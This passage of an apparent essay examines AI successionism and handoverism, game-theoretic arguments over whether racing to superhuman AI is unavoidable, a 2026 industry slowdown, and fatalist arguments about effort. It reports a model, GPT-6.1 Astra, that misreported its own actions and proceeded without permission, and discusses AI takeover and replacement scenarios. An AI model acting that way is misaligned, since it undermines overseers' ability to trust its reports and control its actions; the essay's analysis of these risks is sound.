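It is hard to know how many people think like this. Samuel calls successionism influential and notes that a symposium on worthy successors drew guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. But such an event attracts people who want a successor, and Faggella told a dissenting speaker there that this was probably the only room in the country where the speaker would be in the minority. Teslo thinks the view is uncommon even in San Francisco, though she had lived there for only three weeks.

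Teslo much more often found another view, called "handoverism", in which humanity would survive in comfort but a benevolent AI would decide its future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports this view, though the figure is a guess and not a survey result. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November 2026, but Williams thinks his writing suggests otherwise. Under handoverism, machines would supersede humans without humans going extinct, so its supporters need not agree with Faggella that machines matter more than people.

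In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) considers the word "successionism" too narrow, because many technologists reject replacement by separate machines but want people to become digital beings themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2017 that people could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main one. Torres argues that ordinary humans would not last long beside digital beings, because the humans would be useless and would take up resources.

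Torres may well be right about what would happen, and Moravec described much the same outcome. But Torres sometimes treats people who fail to foresee a bad result as if they wanted it. Amodei has written about digital minds and their risks, and Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

The same caution applies to Elon Musk, who fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page in 2015 because Page wanted to let digital minds take over. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that Musk posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Musk praised what the machines might do but did not say what should happen to people, though many readers took him to be endorsing replacement.

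### If the flame went out

The second premise is the easiest to attack. As with Moravec's mind children, nobody could be sure that the machines felt anything, and if they did not, replacing people with them would put out Faggella's flame. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to think that we can never know whether an artificial mind is real, but he answers that the moral question stays open because a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt. That is a fair philosophical answer, but the doubt is still a good reason for people to keep having children, because they can build machines without dying out, and dying out by mistake would be hard to reverse.

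The machines might also be conscious and nasty. Shiller assumes that it will be comparatively easy to avoid passing on human vices, and Dietrich expects engineers to remove at least some of the parts of the mind that cause bad behaviour. Both imagine a designer who chooses each trait, but today's engineers mostly train their systems on human writing and discover the resulting traits afterwards. If that writing preserves the human spirit, as the researcher told Samuel, it also preserves human spite, racism and fraud.

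Sutton told Patel that people should be proud of moving from an age of replication, in which they have children without understanding how intelligence works, to an age of design, in which they understand the minds they make. That reason for pride does not yet apply to AI systems that nobody fully understands.

### Valuable to whom?

Samuel's objection would apply even to machines that were happy and kind. She writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Nobody can stand outside every point of view and judge that the universe would be better with a different species. This is a good reply to cosmic arguments, which often assume that whatever comes next is an improvement. Sutton describes four great stages of the universe, from dust through stars, planets and life to designed beings. They may well come in that order, but a later stage isn't necessarily better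 than an earlier one.

It answers Shiller less completely, because his argument does not need a cosmic point of view. The machines' lives would be valuable to the machines themselves. He thinks our attachment to our own species resembles bias in favour of our own sex or race, and that a fair judge would set it aside. Page had the same idea when he accused Musk of "speciesism".

Shiller is right that being human does not excuse cruelty to a conscious machine. But deciding not to build a race of blissful machines differs from racism, because racism wrongs people who exist and this decision would wrong nobody. Similarly, a parent who feeds her own children instead of having ten happier ones is not biased against the ten.

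Shiller could ask the humanist why burning the coal is wrong if nobody is wronged by not being created and the people in the ruined climate would not exist if it had not been burned. She has to answer that we owe decent conditions to whoever does come to exist, but do not owe existence to anyone. Many people believe this, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain why it should be true.

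Samuel does not want to keep humanity exactly as it is. She thinks people have always changed themselves and that humanists have failed to say which changes they want. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making artificial offspring could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. A humanist could accept this argument, since it gives no reason to stop having human children.

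### The people who would have to make way

Most people alive today have plans, and many have children. Even a painless replacement would upset many of those plans, and nobody has asked these people whether they accept it. Teslo cannot see what role the consent of most of humanity plays, and Williams says that even handover, which lets everybody live, is extremely unpopular with the public.

Sutton warned Patel against feeling entitled, as if people should always have things their own way because they were here first. Faggella asks people to set politeness aside and consider the cosmic questions. Neither of these successionist answers deals with consent. Being here first may not entitle people to stay forever, but they would still be owed notice, and the superiority of their successors would not justify removing them.

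Shiller takes consent seriously, which limits what his argument can justify. He defends a replacement that people choose, that takes generations and that requires little sacrifice from them. In his four steps, Sutton predicts a replacement that happens because nobody can prevent it and because the most intelligent things end up with the power. If Sutton is right, people who would have refused won't get the choice Shiller wants them to have, so Shiller's argument is no reason to feel better about Sutton's prediction.

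## Does competition make superhuman machines unavoidable?

Vinge, Moravec, de Garis and Sutton all rely at some point on the premise that a ban only lets a rival build superhuman machines first. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on. But whether rivals who all understood the danger would stop together depends on what each stands to gain by racing and what each expects the others to do.

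### Two games

Suppose two developers, which could be companies or countries, are each deciding whether to race towards superhuman AI or hold back. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them. The values are the same for the other.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| First game: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| First game: race | 4 | 1 |
| Second game: hold back | 4 | 0 |
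| Second game: race | 3 | 1 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This can happen even when both are intelligent and understand the danger. Vinge's governments, which are terrified but press on anyway, seem to be playing this game.

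The second game swaps the 3 and the 4. It is usually called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them could leave and catch a hare. Both developers now do best if both hold back, but holding back alone is still the worst result. If the other developer holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. So holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. At 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. At 40 per cent, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8.

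Even the first game does not make a race unavoidable, because people can change the payoffs. If a treaty imposes a penalty of more than 1 point for racing, each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does. The penalty has to be larger if inspectors miss some of the cheats. For example, 4 points is enough as long as inspectors catch more than one cheat in four.

Restraint is also easier to sustain if the developers face the same choice every year, because each can hold back for as long as the other does. A developer that cheats gains 1 point that year but loses 2 in every later year, when both get 1 instead of 3. On these figures, cheating brings no gain on average if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. But a singularity might be the last round. If nobody can punish the first developer to build a superhuman machine, rivals have to punish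 cheating while the cheat is still working towards one.

### How expecting a race can start one

When drivers hear that petrol stations are about to run dry, they hurry to fill their tanks, which empties the stations. The second game works in the same way. If two developers each think the other is 80 per cent likely to hold back, both will hold back, but if each puts the chance at 20 per cent, both will race, even though the payoffs are the same. In either case, the developers will feel that events have proved them right.

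Anyone who convinces these developers that superhuman machines are inevitable also tells each of them that the other will probably race. If they believe it, they race, and the forecast comes true. Fisher and Severini similarly write that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen made the more general point that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences" (quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, 2026).

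Belief makes this difference only in the second game. In the first, the developers race regardless of what they expect each other to do. A developer in the second game still needs a good reason to expect restraint, and can't simply decide to be more trusting, because it gets 0 if it holds back while its rival races.

A promise is weak evidence that a developer will hold back. A developer who secretly means to race still wants the other to hold back, because its payoff is 3 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Honest and dishonest developers would therefore make the same promise, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 about games of this kind. Letting in inspectors is better evidence, because a developer who meant to cheat would have something to lose by letting them in.

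Trust is also harder with more rivals. Suppose there are five other developers and the arrangement fails if any one of them races. If each is 80 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only about 33 per cent. Each would have to be about 87 per cent likely to hold back for joining them to be worthwhile.

### Which game fits AI?

The main difference between the games is whether winning alone is better than nobody winning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines that bear on this. According to the "dominance" doctrine, the first to build superintelligence will keep control of it and be able to neutralise every rival's defences easily. Racing alone then brings an enormous prize, as in the first game. According to the "extinction" doctrine, humanity will probably lose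 control of such a machine, so there is no prize, and a developer who was sure of this would have no selfish reason to race. According to the "replacement" doctrine, AI will take over much of people's work without overturning the economic and political order, so companies would compete over it much as they compete over anything else.

Many people hold a mixture of the first two views, which a small change to the first game can represent. In the changed game, winning with a machine that stays under control is worth 4, and a machine that escapes control is worth 0 to everybody. A developer who gives any winner a 60 per cent chance of keeping control should value racing alone at 2.4 and a race between both at 0.6. Holding back together is still worth 3. This makes the first game a version of the second, and holding back is again better once the other developer is more than 50 per cent likely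 to do it. Only a developer more than 75 per cent confident of control would still prefer racing alone to a joint pause.

Much therefore depends on whether anybody can control these machines, a technical question that experiments can help answer. Unfortunately, the most confident developer may push everyone else into racing. If one company is 90 per cent sure of keeping control, it will race. A more cautious rival who knows this will race too, because with these numbers even a risky race is better than letting somebody else win.

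*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up once a race had started. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

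Suppose *n* teams have abilities spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, and no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

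The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when *μ* is 1. At that value, the greatest possible difference in ability matters exactly as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any abilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
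| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, rivalry greatly increases the risk of disaster, even though every team fears one. Halving the enmity between two teams that don't know how advanced either of them is removes the risk completely. Surprisingly, the risk grows when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is behind is tempted to gamble, and a leader who knows that someone is close has to cut corners to stay ahead. This complicates any agreement, because inspectors checking whether each team was keeping its word would probably also find out how advanced it was. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

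No team in this model can choose not to build an AI, so the results can't show that a race is unavoidable. They show that the danger of a race depends heavily on how many teams take part and how they feel about each other. The paper recommends merging teams, building trust and agreeing to abandon the race to the bottom.

### What a believer in inevitability has to assume

Rivalry is only one part of the case for inevitability. Fisher and Severini identify three other questions that anyone who forecasts a transformation by AI has to answer, openly or not:

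- Can people build an intelligence that is not biological, and would they know if they had?
- How much history should a forecaster use to find trends, and will those trends continue?
- Will new ideas keep outrunning the bottlenecks that slow progress down?

On the last question, they imagine three worlds. In the first, bottlenecks grow faster than innovations and progress stagnates. In the second, the two keep pace. A singularity requires the third, in which each innovation makes the next one easier. They cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which suggests ideas are getting harder to find.

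The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known believer that the singularity is inevitable, accepts that each individual technology eventually levels off. He argues that a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps speeding up. His critic Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks overall progress will level off too. But Modis has misjudged where growth would level off. In 2005 he fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72 per cent, but it has reached about 92 per cent in the United States.

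Someone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of the answers to all three questions. A person who was 90 per cent sure of each answer, and treated them as independent, should be only about 73 per cent sure of all three. Fisher and Severini think complete certainty resembles faith more than science. They also suspect that this faith gets into more modest forecasts through surveys of experts. In the surveys Bostrom used, about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the people asking the questions.

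Doubts about the first question are less convincing than they were in January 2025, now that computers do original mathematics. But all three questions are about whether progress would continue if people kept working on it. Someone could be certain of all three answers and still think a treaty could stop the work. The case for inevitability therefore depends heavily on the argument from competition.

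In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston criticizes the claim that AI will shape the future whether anyone likes it or not. People who make this claim often compare doubters to the weavers who resisted mechanical looms. The ethicist calls this misleading and regards it as the latest version of an old deterministic view of technology. Mechanical looms did spread despite the resistance, but they are only one case, and a fair test has to include technologies that people gave up.

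### Technologies that people left alone

Technologies that were never built are easy to overlook. Few people know, for example, that the physicist Edward Teller had plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which nobody built. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the governance of AI, describes this and many other cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt technologies end up in footnotes, and because it is tempting to assume afterwards that they would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

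Some of his cases are poor evidence. He says that electric cars lost popularity in the United States after the 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, not because they had weighed the risks. The useful cases for AI are those in which somebody wanted a technology, could probably have had it, and gave it up because of the harm it might do.

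The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects situations in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but left it alone because of harm to others. The group summarised its first three case studies in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*.

The first is geoengineering, which here means scattering particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might be worth $1 to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have blocked most of the research, even small experiments. But after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

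The second is nuclear power. Safety rules have made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants to practise on, engineers stopped learning how to make them cheaper, so limits on using the technology also slowed its development. The third is human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but regulators get the blame for approvals that go wrong and little credit for those that go well.

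All three cases show that social norms can outweigh large incentives. AI Impacts is cautious about applying this to AI, mainly because of who would gain. A cooler planet benefits everybody, so no single company had much reason to defy the taboo on geoengineering, whereas a company that builds a better AI can sell it. A taboo on research is also easier to enforce in a young field than in one where thousands of people have already made their careers.

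Military cases are closer to AI in this respect, because a state keeps the advantage for itself. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. By Verfassungsblog's count, states considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The clearest failure is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

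This record is impressive, but it is mostly about stopping other countries from copying a weapon that already existed, and nobody stopped the first bomb. If a single superhuman machine could endanger the whole world, as AI Impacts thinks possible, a ban that worked only as well as the nuclear one would not be enough, because nine countries have nuclear weapons. However, copying may be harder to prevent than invention. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that invention requires money, skilled people and a good legal system in one place, while copying is much easier once the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits.

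Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. But the United States, which had given up its own programme in 1969, never restarted it, partly because it had nuclear weapons and did not think it needed biological ones too. A vaccine factory can hide a weapons laboratory, and AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous AI may likewise look just like one updating a search engine.

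Human cloning is the most encouraging of the famous cases. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a person. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a related taboo, announcing in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sent him to prison, and the taboo largely held. It could hold because two edited children do not threaten anyone else. Cloning also offers little money or power, so there was never much competition to do it.

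AI lacks several features that seem to have helped restrain technologies in the past. Maas lists a long and uncertain path to the goal with nothing profitable along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI companies earn money at every step, and several of them are at the frontier. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA did drop a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" because it wanted more practical uses of computers, but others built such machines a few decades later.

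### The slowdown of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made an argument very like Vinge's. He wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

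By June his company, Anthropic, was less sure. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the company, then worth 965 billion dollars and about to sell shares to the public, had suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. A developer who thought it was playing the second game would set conditions like these. In early September, Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thought that no company understood how to control and monitor its models well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

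On 12 September Amodei called for a global slowdown. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

These statements were easy to make, and a company that meant to race would have made them too. Amodei's offer to let in outsiders was more informative. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also describes the international agreements Amodei wanted. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.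 A harder one would require countries to test models before release. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

Amodei argued that a country gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" by slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weakest for self-improving AI. A few missiles more or less made little difference to deterrence, but believers in the dominance doctrine think a small lead in self-improving AI could grow until nobody could catch up.

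On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was more capable than earlier ones but less honest about what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

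This is a counterexample to the idea that a company in a race will release whatever it can. But a model that misleads its users is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have lost little by holding it back. OpenAI also kept building models. It said it would work on the safety of later ones, which it expected to be even more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The pressure to race remains. ABC News lists rivalry at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump, whose administration does not want to lose its lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI postponed its sale while it worked on safety. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that other parts of the industry were still pushing to accelerate, and within days ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026)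 reported a split over whether to coordinate a slowdown at all.

Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading countries, it can't do much to reassure either of them about the other.

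Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None is law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the trend in METR's original chart continues, the length of tasks AI can complete will grow more than twentyfold in that time.

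Limiting the pace of AI development also requires a way to measure it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains. Inspectors can't count algorithmic ideas the way they can count chips, which is fairly easy. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so counting chips would still be useful.

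### Hard to stop, or unstoppable?

"You can't stop it" can mean that stopping superhuman machines would take more cooperation than rivals are likely to manage, or that people could stop them for a time, perhaps for decades, before somebody broke the ban. It is a claim of inevitability only if it means that nothing people could do would ever prevent them.

There is very good evidence that a ban on superhuman machines would be hard to establish and enforce. AI is profitable at every step of its development, several companies and at least two great powers want it, and violations might be hard to detect. A person could reasonably bet heavily against a ban.

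The second claim is probably true as well. People have held back nuclear weapons, geoengineering and cloning for decades, though never perfectly, and AI looks harder to hold back than most of these. All the companies' 2026 proposals belong here, because the companies wanted to build the same machines more slowly. Amodei wanted to give "risk prevention" time to keep up. If researchers learned to control such machines during a twenty-year delay, the delay would have been worthwhile even if the machines then arrived.

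Nobody has come close to establishing the third claim. That would require showing that no treaty could ever make the losses from racing outweigh the gains, and that no inspectors could ever catch enough cheats. Neither Vinge, in his few sentences, nor Sutton, in his four steps, tries to show this. But nobody has shown how to make a ban last forever either.

Whether people can prevent superhuman machines may also change over time. If AI Impacts is right that copying is harder to prevent than inventing, a ban will be easiest to enforce before anyone has built such a machine. After that, rivals will know that it can be done and may be able to steal the design, so a development that people could have stopped in 2026 might be impossible to stop a few years later.

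## If the outcome is certain, is effort pointless?

Ancient philosophers found most of the flaws in the argument that effort is pointless when the outcome is certain, which they usually applied to illness. If it is already too late to stop superhuman machines from arriving, the same argument seems to imply that people may as well stop working on the problem.

### The idle argument

Cicero set out the argument in *On Fate*, which he wrote in 44 BC and which the Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English. It goes like this:

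1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called this the idle argument because anyone who followed it would do nothing. It is an equally good argument against eating dinner or looking both ways before crossing a road. Cicero added that it works without the word "fated". Either it has been true from all eternity that you will recover or it has been false, and the same conclusion follows. This version assumes only that every statement about the future is already true or false, so it doesn't depend on gods or laws of nature.

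Aristotle probably rejected that assumption. *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that on the most common reading he thought "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is not yet true or false. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, could not give this answer because he believed that fate governs everything. He replied that fate joins some events to others. Even if Laius is fated to have a son called Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman to have him. If the wrestler Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. Likewise, a patient may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, in which case the call is fated too.

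Chrysippus accepted that some outcomes are "simple", meaning they happen no matter what anyone does. The idle argument is right about these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that a mortal being will die at some time. Cicero's example was that Socrates would die on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, considers this a bad choice because the day depended on what Socrates did. His friends had offered to smuggle him out of prison before his execution, and he might have lived for years if he had gone.

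Chrysippus's reply did not satisfy some ancient critics. Carneades, a sceptic, argued that if earlier causes produced everything, nothing would be in our power. He thought some things clearly are in our power, so he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Alexander of Aphrodisias later used the idle argument against the Stoics again, and *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one version of it succeeds against them. But these are objections to the belief that *everything* is fated. Someone who thinks a singularity is inevitable can still believe that people freely decide everything else.

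### From "it will happen" to "it will happen whatever I do"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism says that Chrysippus's reply seems exactly right, but that it is not at all clear where the version without the word "fated" goes wrong. Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) offers a precise answer. His example is an argument that was popular in London during the bombing. When the siren sounds, the argument goes, either you will be killed in the raid or you won't. If you will, any precautions will fail. If you won't, you don't need them. So there is no point in going to the shelter.

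Dummett grants the fatalist that you will either die in the raid or survive it. He even grants that, on one understanding of "if", someone who is going to survive can truly say, "If I take no precautions, I will survive." On this understanding, an "if" sentence is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. But this makes it very easy for such a sentence to be true, since a false first half is enough. Someone who never puts a hand in a furnace can truly say both "If I put my hand in, it won't burn" and "If I put my hand in, it will burn."

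The same goes for the Londoner who takes shelter and lives. On this understanding of "if," the sentences "If I take no precautions, I will survive" and "If I take no precautions, I will die" can both be true, as long as the Londoner does take precautions. To show that the shelter is useless, the fatalist would have to rule out the second sentence, and the first does not rule it out.

It may be easier to see the mistake by listing the ways the bombs could fall.

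| What the bombs hit | If you go to the shelter | If you stay in bed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither building | You live | You live |
| Only your house | You live | You die |
| Only the shelter | You die | You live |
| Both buildings | You die | You die |

If you are going to live and you go to the shelter, the bombs will hit either nothing or only your house. If they hit your house, you live *because* you went. The fatalist ignores this possibility by assuming that the bombs will hit nothing. You don't know where they will fall, so you should go if your house is more likely than the shelter to be the only building hit.

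The step from "it will happen" to "it will happen whatever I do" holds only when the bombs hit both buildings or neither, because then your survival doesn't depend on which building you choose. You can't infer that fact about the bombs from the certainty that you will live or that you will die.

Dummett also noticed that nobody can consistently hold three beliefs about a future event: that some action makes it more likely, that they are free to take that action or not, and that they can know whether the event will happen without considering whether they will take the action. A president who thinks that a treaty would make superhuman machines less likely, and that she is free to sign it, cannot also know that the machines are coming before she has decided whether to sign. If she says she knows, then either she thinks the treaty is useless or she has already decided not to sign. In the second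 case, her forecast is based partly on her own decision, so she can't use it to excuse that decision.

### What a certain arrival leaves open

Anyone who accepts the inevitability claim accepts the independence claim only for the arrival of superhuman machines. Almost everything people care about in a singularity is something other than whether it arrives. People know they will die, but they still quit smoking to delay death, ask to die at home, choose guardians for their children and make wills. They might also be able to influence when a singularity happens, how it happens, what safeguards surround it and who benefits from it.

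The date of the singularity matters a great deal, although people disagree about whether to hasten or delay it. If the machines are going to kill everybody, a ten-year delay gives about eight billion people ten more years of life. If they are going to cure most diseases, the same delay could mean hundreds of millions of preventable deaths, because about 60 million people die every year. How the transition happens matters too, since a slow one would give people far more time to plan than a sudden one.

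Earthquakes show how much safeguards can achieve against something nobody can prevent. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. The next month, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake that released about 500 times as much energy killed about 500 people in Chile. The Haitian earthquake was closer to a capital city, but Chile also had strict building codes and Haiti had hardly any.

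A believer in inevitability might answer, as Vinge did, that competition will remove the safeguards. But some races are more competitive than others. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the chance of disaster varies widely even though some team always completes the AI.

A fatalist who says effort can't change anything would have to show that any superhuman machine leads to the same result, no matter who builds it, when, or how. Some people think such a machine would kill everyone regardless of who built it. If they are right, nobody would benefit, but the date would still be undecided, and so would the number of years people had left.

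The Stoics compared people to a dog tied to a moving cart, which can follow willingly or be dragged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this comparison probably misrepresents Chrysippus's view if it means that our decisions affect only how a fixed outcome comes about. It fits an unstoppable singularity fairly well, except that people might also be able to slow the singularity, influence its direction a little or decide who benefits from it.

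Nissa Seru, who does not expect any meaningful pause in AI development, is a recent example of someone who thinks this way. In *Against Desperation* (2026), she says that AI able to outdo the best human experts will very probably exist within three years and will not be "aligned" in the way its makers want. She thinks people and machines could still flourish together, though many people say that humanity has lost at that point. She blames AI companies and safety researchers for making this harder by treating the machines as enemies. She may be too hopeful about what the machines would want. But although she has given up on preventing them, there is still a lot she wants people to do.

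### Nearly certain defeat

Few people are completely certain that humanity will lose. It is harder to answer someone who thinks it almost certainly will, and that the remaining chance is too small to be worth much effort.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was in roughly this position in April 2022, after about twenty years of work on making superhuman AI safe. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem, or even put up much of a fight, and that people should try to help humanity "die with dignity". His despair was real, although he published the post on April Fools' Day under a title that jokingly announced this as the new strategy of MIRI, the institute he had helped to found.

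Yudkowsky measured dignity by the log odds that humanity survives, so "dying with dignity" does not mean giving up, though it sounds as if it does. The odds of survival are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 1 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 99. A 2 per cent chance is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, which is slightly more than twice as good. Log odds rise by one bit each time the odds double.

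| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 499 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 49 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.00 |

If dignity is measured in bits of log odds, a project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent earns as much dignity as one that raises it from 50 to 66.7 per cent, even though the second adds about 167 times as much to that chance. This measure changes how a small success feels to someone who expects to lose, but not which of two plans is better, because whatever raises the chance of survival also raises the log odds.

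People who dislike the scale can get much the same encouragement from ordinary arithmetic. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, whether the chance goes from 1 to 2 per cent or from 50 to 51.

Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He must have been rounding down a small chance, because doubling a true zero would leave it at zero and earn no bits. His advice makes sense only if the independence claim is false. He thought people's actions affected the outcome, but only slightly.

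In his "Death with Dignity" post, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether dying with dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," he answered, and asked how that would improve the odds of survival. He wanted people to keep doing research and giving warnings, partly because he might be wrong about something fundamental. If an unexpected opportunity appeared, only people still working on the problem could use it.

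He did admit to trying a little less hard than before. He had worked hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 per cent. That was sensible because, as the table shows, one bit of progress adds almost 17 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 1 point near the bottom. A person who can't work at full effort forever should therefore do so when the chances are near the middle.

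Much of the post warns against acting as if a clever plan will work just because everyone will die if it doesn't. Yudkowsky argued that people who reason this way rarely do it only once, and instead assume away each new piece of bad news. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 20 per cent chance of being true, all five will hold about once in 3,000 tries. He also rejected lying to keep people calm and breaking ordinary moral rules to save the world, since he didn't think either would save it.

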